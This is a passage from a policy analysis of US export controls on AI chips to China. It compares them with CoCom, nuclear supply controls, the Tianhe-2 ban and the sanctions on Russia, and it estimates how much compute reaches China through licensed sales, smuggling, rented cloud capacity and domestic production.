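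The two estimates differ on the size of the lead in the 1970s, and neither isolates the delay that the controls caused, since a lead also reflects better universities, richer customers and an earlier start. The second estimate is better evidence of the cost of leakage than of the benefit of the embargo. Both came from officials with a professional interest in the controls. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

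Even a short lag matters in a field that moves quickly. If a technology doubles in performance at a steady pace, then

*performance gap = 2^(years of lag ÷ years per doubling)*

Transistor counts doubled about every two years in this period, so Soviet chips that were two years behind the best Western ones were half as dense, and chips that were five years behind were less than a fifth as dense. A five-year-old machine tool, by contrast, was nearly as useful as a new one.

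### Why Soviet industry struggled and China may not

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's own economy held it back more than CoCom did. The country obtained much of the technology it wanted but used it poorly. Factory managers had quotas to meet and risked missing them if they stopped a production line to install a new process. Enterprises in different industries had few direct dealings, so a plant that needed an unfamiliar material had trouble finding a supplier. One group of Soviet managers made the British exporters of some chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands, the direction to turn and the number of turns.

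The Soviet habit of copying made this worse, because engineers needed years to reproduce a Western production line, and by then Western companies had moved on to the next one.

Chinese companies have been far better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology. They drew heavily on foreign knowledge to enter the solar and battery industries, and by Lind and Mastanduno's figures China now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. Supplier countries are also less willing to withhold technology from China. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

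*Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further and suggests that the controls may speed up Chinese innovation. Its evidence is a run of Chinese successes, including DeepSeek's R1 model and a Huawei phone with a chip made in China. These show that Chinese firms adapted well under pressure, but not that they would have done worse with free access to Nvidia's chips, which would be surprising.

The argument about absorption is more convincing, but it applies better to some goods than to others. Once a company learns a manufacturing process, it can keep using it, but a company that fully understands the H100 still needs tens of thousands of them. China's skill at absorbing technology therefore helps it less with imported chips than with building its own factories, where the harder question is how soon they can produce enough chips.

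### Nuclear supply controls

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) calls the October 2022 chip rules the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation has some appeal, because in both cases a few countries make equipment that everyone else needs.

Nuclear exporters mainly restrict the means of making highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the hardest part of building a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which they agree on what to sell and on what conditions.

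Pakistan got around these restrictions. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistani buyers then shopped for parts across Europe, often choosing components that were not on any control list. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates Pakistan's decision to build a weapon to 1972 and its first weapons-grade uranium to 1983.

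Supply controls cannot account for all eleven of those years. Koch identified the decisions to accelerate in every known nuclear weapons programme and analysed them with event history models, which estimate how likely a decision is at a given time if it has not yet happened. Governments were less likely to speed up their programmes if they had weaker civilian control over the military, and more likely to if their nuclear agencies were more independent. Part of the time a programme takes is therefore unrelated to foreign suppliers. Pakistan chose to slow its programme in 1989, when its leaders decided they already had enough to deter an attack.

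Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines the supply controls themselves, and its title sums up the modest case for them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise concluded that technical controls alone can delay a bomb but cannot prevent one. India's slow progress after its 1974 nuclear test fits this view. A reviewer for South Asian Voices lists the technology restrictions that followed among the reasons, along with the country's limited resources. But one willing supplier can make up for the restraint of many, and the same review points out that many other nuclear states had outside help: France assisted Israel, China assisted Pakistan, and the Soviet Union assisted China until the two fell out.

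Even the delay may be shrinking. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state can now build a basic uranium centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The 1960s design still works, and machine tools and published knowledge have improved since then. AI chips differ because by the time a country can make the 2022 model, the leading companies will have stopped buying it.

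### What the threat of sanctions achieved

The most hopeful finding in the nuclear record is that the threat of sanctions can deter countries from starting weapons programmes. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat credible by writing penalties into law. After that, countries that depended on the United States for trade and protection mostly did not start new programmes, though sanctions still failed to stop those already under way.

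Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following decades. Those that still tried were isolated regimes with little to lose. The selection bias that lowers success rates for sanctions in general therefore also hides much of the effect of the threat of sanctions here.

Export controls were tightening in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to them. Reviewers for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, noted that Miller's later book deals with the demand for nuclear weapons and neglects controls on supply.

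China is a poor candidate for this kind of deterrence because its AI industry was already large in 2022 and the country doesn't rely on American protection. Third countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are better candidates. Their data-centre industries depend on American chips, and they could lose far more than they would gain by diverting those chips to China. If the threat works there, there will be little evidence of it, because the forbidden shipments will never take place.

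### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

The closest precedent has the same sender and target as the AI chip controls, and almost the same product. China's National University of Defense Technology built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer with 32,000 ordinary Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators. In June 2013 it ranked first in the TOP500, which compares supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. It scored 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion calculations a second.

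In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List because it believed their machines contributed to nuclear weapons research. Intel confirmed in April that it could not get a licence to supply the chips for a planned upgrade.

Fourteen months later, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi became the fastest computer in the world, with 40,960 processors designed in China and no American ones. It scored 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2 and more than five times that of the fastest American machine. China held first place from 2013 until 2018.

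The ban is unlikely to have led to TaihuLight, though many commentators took the machine as proof that the ban had backfired. TaihuLight was unveiled fourteen months after the ban, which is too short a time to design a new processor, manufacture 41,000 of them and get the whole machine running. The Chinese government had been paying for domestic supercomputer chips for years, and an earlier Sunway machine was already using them in 2011. The ban probably strengthened the case for that existing policy.

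Tianhe-2 gives a better measure of the delay. The university had planned the upgrade for about 2015, but without Intel's accelerators it had to design a replacement, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine entered the TOP500 in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflops. This one project was therefore two to three years late, and the loss of Intel's chips may have caused only part of that delay, since large supercomputers often run late anyway.

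TaihuLight also moved data to and from memory slowly, a weakness the ranking didn't reflect. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on memory, it scored 0.37 petaflops against 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2, which it had replaced at the top of the ranking. For some scientific work, TaihuLight was the slower machine. A Chinese AI chip that matches an American one in peak speed may likewise be slower on some tasks.

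The refusal did not even stop its named targets from getting American processors. Lind and Mastanduno report that the National University of Defense Technology kept obtaining Intel chips for its supercomputers. They quote Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, who judged the ban completely ineffective against sales through shell companies.

China's success in 2016 is weaker evidence about today's controls than it first seems. The 2015 restriction applied to finished chips for a few named buyers, and other Chinese designers could still buy foreign design software and chipmaking machines. The rules since 2022 also restrict many of those machines. A government can pay whatever it takes to build 41,000 processors for a single prestigious computer, but AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips, replace them every few years and have to earn back the cost.

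### Electronics for Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies barred the sale of a long list of electronic parts to Russia to weaken its arms industry, which relies on foreign components. For *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024), the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, examined almost 2,800 foreign components from captured or destroyed Russian weapons.

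Russia's imports dropped sharply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered. The KSE Institute (2024) found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported $8.77 billion of the goods that Ukraine's partners consider most important on the battlefield, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Under a wider definition of critical goods, the figure was $22.23 billion.

Supply routes to Russia had changed more than the totals. Most of the goods now came through intermediaries in third countries, including China, with Hong Kong as an important hub. Almost half of the goods were still products of companies from the sanctioning countries, according to bne IntelliNews. Korhonen and Simola, two economists at the Bank of Finland, reached a slightly more favourable view of the sanctions from trade data. They found that countries outside the coalition had replaced only some of the goods Russia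 could no longer buy from coalition members.

Russia also paid more. Between 2021 and 2024 the price of export-controlled goods from China rose by an average of 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere, according to another Bank of Finland study, reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). One example is ball bearings, which Bryant Grinder's machines once helped the Soviet Union to make. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76 per cent while the quantity fell 13 per cent, according to Fortune (2025), so the average price roughly doubled.

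Higher prices mean that import values understate the fall in the quantity of goods imported. If prices had risen 40 per cent, for example, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean a 36 per cent fall in quantity (0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.64).

The gap has since widened. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, put the premium on critical goods from China at about 300 per cent in 2025, though the premium across all of Russia's suppliers was much lower. The KSE Institute (2026) compares prices per item and per kilogram within each category of goods, and makes no claim about what caused the difference. Russia may be buying better products within a category than other countries do, and some traders may overstate prices to move money abroad. But sanctions are the obvious explanation for most of a gap this large.

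Russia's arms industry grew despite the controls and the high price of electronics. By most outside estimates, it built several times as many long-range missiles in 2023 as in 2021, and production of attack drones rose even faster. It might have built more without the controls.

One reason is that electronics are a small part of a weapon's cost. If they made up 5 per cent of the cost of a missile, doubling their price would raise the total by only 5 per cent. Chips are the largest single expense in an AI data centre, and if they made up half of the cost, doubling their price would raise the total by 50 per cent. A premium that Russia's military can ignore could therefore change how much computing power a Chinese company buys.

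### How AI chips compare

The four cases differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| Case | Suppliers | Obsolescence | Quantity needed | Target's industry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Many firms in up to 17 countries | Fast for chips, slow for machine tools | Often a few machines | Good science, poor at spreading new technology | At most about 2–5 years in electronics, on the 1978 estimate |
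| Nuclear supply | A few exporting states, plus some secret helpers | Very slow | Enough equipment to reach a first bomb | Often weak | Years, but nobody has separated it from domestic causes |
| Tianhe-2 | Intel, with domestic designs in progress | Fast | Tens of thousands of processors, once | Strong in design | 2–3 years for one machine, none for the top ranking |
| Russian weapons | Hundreds of makers and traders | Slow, since old parts will do | Large numbers of cheap parts, constantly | Weak in electronics | Months, followed by higher prices |
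| AI chips since 2022 | One dominant designer and one leading manufacturer | Fast | Hundreds of thousands of costly chips, constantly | Strong and well funded | Not yet settled |

The small number of suppliers is the main advantage the United States has now. Russia can buy a basic microcontroller from any of a hundred distributors, but for several years only Nvidia sold the chips AI companies most wanted, and a single Taiwanese company made them. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the technology is as concentrated among American allies today as it was under CoCom, but they doubt that the allies will stay together. No partner has a rule on foreign-made chips that reaches as far as the American one. When Washington announced restrictions before its partners did, Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile.

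Like the goods in the Russian case, AI chips are ordinary commercial products with buyers all over the world, and they are small and valuable enough to be worth smuggling. Both features favour the target. But while a few suitcases of parts can keep a missile factory going for some time, a leading AI laboratory needs truckloads of servers, which are harder to hide and use a lot of electricity.

The nuclear comparison is most misleading about how long a delay lasts. A state that wants the bomb needs a few tens of kilograms of enriched uranium for its first weapon, and once it can make that much, the delay is over. An AI developer that catches up with one generation of chips must immediately start catching up with the next. Denial can therefore keep a rival a few years behind for decades, as happened to the Soviet Union in electronics, but only if the country imposing the controls keeps supplying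 its own side with better technology.

These cases suggest a delay of a few months to about five years for one generation of hardware. The shortest delays were for cheap goods with many sellers, unlike AI chips, and the longest was for an adversary that was worse than China at using what it stole. A reasonable starting guess is about two or three years, as with the Tianhe-2 upgrade, though this rests on a single machine. If chip performance doubles every two years, a three-year delay would leave Chinese buyers with chips about a third as good as the best available.

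That guess applies to the early years of the controls. The Soviet Union cut its lag in microelectronics by about half in a decade, mostly by theft and purchase. China can use the same methods, and it also has a capable industry of its own.

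## How restricted computing power still reaches the target

Goods that a sender refuses to sell often reach the target through a third country. The political scientist Bryan Early studied this trade in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), mainly in cases of American sanctions since 1950. Some governments help a target for political reasons and at their own expense, as the Soviet Union and later Venezuela did by supplying Cuba with cheap oil and credit. In other cases, private firms trade with the target for profit and their government allows it. After Washington cut off trade with Iran, merchants in Dubai bought American goods and shipped them across the Gulf, even though the United Arab Emirates depended on the United States for its defence.

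Early found that the sender's own allies are especially likely to host this commercial kind of sanctions-busting. Their firms can easily get the goods, and their leaders expect the sender not to punish them severely. Sanctions are also more likely to fail when the target has such trading partners. If chip controls follow the same pattern, restricted chips should reach China mainly through trading centres on good terms with Washington, moved by people seeking profit.

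### Four sources of compute

Chinese organisations get their computing power from four sources:

*compute available to China = licensed imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + compute rented abroad*

Licensed imports here include chips that fell below the thresholds when Nvidia sold them and so needed no licence. Smuggled chips and rented compute count as leakage.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts a number on every term, counting chips up to about the end of 2025:

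| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and the author, Aqib Zakaria, is confident only of the order of magnitude. Just over half of the total came through smuggling or renting. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

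A companion article for ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million, by working backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two writers compared their estimates only after finishing them. The match gives the figure only limited support, because the second writer admits to a good deal of guesswork and two rough estimates can agree by luck.

Customs records give some independent support for ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, which is about 9 per cent of the world's total without rented compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there.

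### Chips sold with permission

The first American rules left lawful sales largely intact. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 of the slower A800s in the year before the October 2023 package stopped those sales. By ChinaTalk's figures, these two chips supplied a third of all the foreign AI compute that China has lawfully imported since 2020, and the H20 supplied nearly half. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

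Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for those H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than an H100 cost. They were paying for the H20's fast memory, which makes the chip arguably better than an H100 at running a trained model. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates what China gained from lawful sales.

Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H20, H100 and H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). If these were all H200s at an assumed price of about $30,000 each, China received 80,000 chips in three months, which added more than a third as much compute as all its H20s had. Washington was prepared to allow far more, since licences reportedly let each customer buy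 up to 75,000 H200s (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026). But Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and no longer includes any in its sales forecast.

Halting legal sales may push some buyers towards smugglers. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while Washington was restricting the H20. Epoch AI reports that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the restriction ended, though it is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing limited H20 imports. Licensed sales can therefore reduce smuggling while increasing the total compute China gets.

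### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so Epoch AI made two estimates of their trade, one from evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one from the market inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected a dozen cases from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that compute:

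- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, but it also states that most of the front company's orders ended up there.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inspection found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Megaspeed says that it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

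Epoch AI then discounted these allegations because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In its model, anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips could have gone there.

The next step affects the estimate most, because Epoch AI had to assume the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists had found. It settled on a median of about 25 per cent. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total really reached China. The whole trade would then be 600,000 if that was a quarter of it, or 300,000 if it was half.

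Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That assumption is sensible, but the range is still very wide, at 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

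The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found a similar number a month later. Sales per seller are much harder to establish, so Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with higher figures for the months of the H20 restriction. It then adds an estimate for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

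Epoch AI combined the two estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain number thousands of times and records the spread of results. It averaged the draws from both estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

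The lower end of that interval is probably too high. Averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the interval, which is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but these two share some evidence. Supermicro's products appear in both the reports on the Chinese market and the indictment. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, although its own diversion estimate allows for 180,000.

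Other estimates are somewhat lower. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 is 312,000. Much of the difference between estimates comes from assumptions about which chip models smugglers carried, because one B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

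These three estimates are not independent evidence. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted the think tank's method for its resale estimate. A single piece of news can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which raised it by almost a third.

### What customs records add

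Trade statistics offer evidence that doesn't depend on a detection rate. When goods move between countries, both customs services should record them, and a large gap between their records suggests that someone misdescribed the goods on one side.

Juniewicz applied this method for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because exporters in Malaysia have a strong reason to hide restricted chips and importers in China have little.

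If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route could account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. The conversion is rough because some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and compute per dollar varies between chips.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives larger figures. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They don't convert this into a number of chips. If an H100 and its share of the servers, networking and cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. The 1.5-gigawatt figure extends into 2026, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's,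 but it would fit the upper half of Epoch AI's range more easily than the lower half.

Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of suspect 2026 trade in public statistics. Their most striking finding is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This gap is weak evidence of smuggling on its own, as they partly acknowledge. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent, so an ordinary Taiwanese server shipped lawfully to China through Malaysia also adds to the gap.

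SemiAnalysis has better evidence on prices. The trade category includes cheap general-purpose servers, yet the average machine reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia costs $350,000 to $450,000, and that average rose sharply in 2026. Such high prices suggest that many of these machines contain AI chips, but they don't show which chips or whether the buyer had a licence. SemiAnalysis also sells the databases behind its charts and advertises them in the article, so its totals warrant some caution until other researchers can check them.

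C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, likewise found a consistent pattern of chip movements in a six-month sample of government records. It counted only chips named in documents and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the volume.

Officials have stopped very little of this trade in transit. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million on their way between two other Asian countries, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers had been falsely declared as electrical components. The seizure equals about 0.4 per cent of the gap that Juniewicz found in two years of Malaysian trade.

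### How much of China's stock smuggling supplies

By Epoch AI's reckoning, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. The smuggled share of the stock inside China is then

*smuggled share = smuggled chips ÷ (1.2 million + smuggled chips)*

| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
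| Total inside China | 1.49 million | 1.86 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled share | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Smuggled share with ChinaTalk's 1.03 million rented units added to the total | 12% | 23% | 42% |

The high estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than five times the low one, but their share of China's AI compute is only three times as large, because smuggled chips also add to the total. At the high estimate, most of the AI compute in China got there illegally.

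Epoch AI judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling is unlikely to bring China the millions of chips it would need to significantly narrow the gap with the big American cloud companies. The high estimate of 1.6 million chips is 8 per cent of the world total. Smuggling can still matter a great deal to Chinese laboratories that have few other ways to get the best chips.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones. Nvidia would not repair a large cluster built from them, and ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how well other engineers could. Buyers also pay more for them, with mark-ups of about 28 and 106 per cent in two cases where Epoch AI lists both the manufacturer's price and the resale price.

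### Compute rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres legally, and they did so in large, public deals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent, one of China's biggest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tencent could not lawfully import these chips, which together provide about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

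Even firms on the Entity List could take part in this trade through subsidiaries. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) recounts a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker. The US put its Chinese parent, Inspur, on the Entity List in 2023 but left Aivres off. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped technology worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia, including over $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The machines ultimately served ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and other Chinese customers.

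The total is more uncertain than any other part of the identity. King used Epoch AI's sales data to set an upper limit. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computers left about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American AI laboratories use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and company documents have revealed.

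King thinks the truth is probably near the lower limit. Chinese companies cannot plausibly be renting most of the world's spare AI compute, so the upper limit is not very informative. But the lower limit includes only deals that became public, so the real figure is likely somewhat higher. ChinaTalk allowed for undiscovered rentals and estimated the figure at about 1 million. It also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

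Rented compute on this scale would add more than half to what China owns. In October 2026, before the US restricted renting, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China's remote access would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It expected China's total from all sources to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million.

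Chinese companies seem able to train large models on chips they rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But that delay seems to matter little when training takes place inside a single data centre, where the chips exchange data with each other. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, and some customers will also worry that a foreign government could cut them off.

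### What the November rule could close

The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this channel. The Treasury Department, which also runs American financial sanctions, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Tencent's Japanese contract would be about fifty times the rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100s, so the rule easily covers most of the large public deals. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refused every application and every provider complied, China would lose most of its rented compute, which is more than a third of ChinaTalk's total.

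The actual loss will probably be smaller. The Bureau will decide applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that still applies to many direct sales, so a more lenient administration could approve most of them. The exemption for commercial recommender systems could also cover a lot of computing at ByteDance, whose main products recommend videos. The same chips can train a language model, and a data-centre owner may struggle to tell which job a customer is running.

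The rule also concerns exports and overseas data centres, but Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. An export rule doesn't easily apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to a site in Texas, because the chip never leaves the country.

Smuggling may replace some of the lost rentals. Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Many of those chips will go to lawful buyers, but a sudden supply of second-hand servers in Southeast Asia, just as Chinese companies are losing access to them, gives smugglers an opportunity.

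### How closely the leakage follows the sanctions pattern

Early's account predicts well which countries computing power passes through on its way to China. Singapore, Malaysia and Japan all have good relations with Washington, and Japan is a treaty ally. The firms involved wanted profitable customers, and there is no sign that any government supplied China with Nvidia chips as a political favour. Trade also moved to whichever channel was open, from the H800 to the H20, then to smuggled Blackwells and rented servers, much as Russian importers shifted to new intermediaries after 2022.

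Washington has also been hesitant to punish the intermediaries, as Early would expect. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. The Emirates, Early's leading example of a friendly country that helped a target, gained easier access to chips that July. The Bureau takes a harder line in its November rule, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats resemble secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for dealing with a target.

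The amount of leakage is harder to predict from the sanctions record, but a rough comparison with Russia is possible. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying at that rate without controls, it would have obtained 4 to 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, it actually got about 1.9 million from foreign sources, including smuggled and rented compute, which is roughly two-fifths to a half of what it would have bought. Russia's imports of the most important battlefield goods had recovered to 90 per cent of their earlier value by 2023, although higher prices meant it got fewer goods for the money.

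This comparison overstates the controls' effect, because the 20 million includes chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres and would never have sold to China. Even so, chip controls seem to have held back more than the electronics sanctions on Russia did. One likely reason is that chip smuggling depends heavily on a few big operations, as the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations suggest. Investigators can stop a large part of the trade by exposing one operation, whereas the small traders who supplied Russia were easy to replace.

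Renting chips has no close equivalent in the older cases. The Soviet shipyard kept its Japanese milling machines regardless of what the Japanese government later decided, and a smuggled B200 in Shenzhen will work until it breaks. But a rented B200 in Johor stays under the control of a company that needs American chips for its next data centre. The US government allowed renting to become the largest single source of Chinese computing power, but it can cut back renting faster than any other channel.

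## How the target replaces foreign chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China's own chip industry supplied about a third of the AI compute available to the country by the end of 2025. If Washington does curb chip rentals, Chinese companies will depend more on that industry, because chips designed and made in China don't need an American export licence. Critics of the controls argue that Washington built up this industry by shutting out foreign competition.

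### How a restriction helps domestic producers

A refusal to sell affects the target's market much as an import ban would. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's better products, and they can charge those customers more. Guaranteed demand makes it safer to invest in a factory that takes years to pay for itself. Officials who might have let the industry struggle now have a reason to subsidise it.

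Smugglers' mark-ups can make Chinese chips much more competitive on price. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with the Ascend 950DT from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It assumes the Huawei chip costs $20,000. The B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, so a buyer who wanted raw speed and could buy either chip would choose Nvidia's. But a smuggler's mark-up of 106 per cent, the higher of the two mentioned earlier, would raise the B300's price to about $82,000 and cut its advantage to about 1.6 times. The two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar at normal prices, so with the mark-up Huawei's would offer about twice as much.

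New customers also help a chipmaker improve its product. AI companies push chips to their limits and find faults in the software that runs on them, which is how Nvidia built much of its software advantage. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit similarly now that scarcity is leading Chinese laboratories to turn to its Ascend chips.

A sender can hinder this replacement by also withholding what the domestic producer needs. Huawei relies on a Chinese factory that needs foreign machines, and on memory that China has only begun to make. American rules restrict both the machines and the memory, which makes it harder for Huawei to supply the customers it gains from the chip controls.

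### What earlier restrictions did to Chinese firms

The closest precedent is a 2007 Bureau of Industry and Security rule requiring licences for certain civilian goods that could end up in military use in China. The Bureau's draft covered 77 categories of goods, but the final version dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods before 2007 and compares them with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

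The first group's imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 per cent relative to the second group's, and other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Research spending in the first group rose by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent, while sales fell by about 3 per cent. When the researchers matched the firms more closely, the patent results held but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

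Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded most. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent, an increase of 0.07 applications per firm each year from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, so a firm that won its customers after 2007 by inventing something counts as if it had served them all along. This could exaggerate the response.

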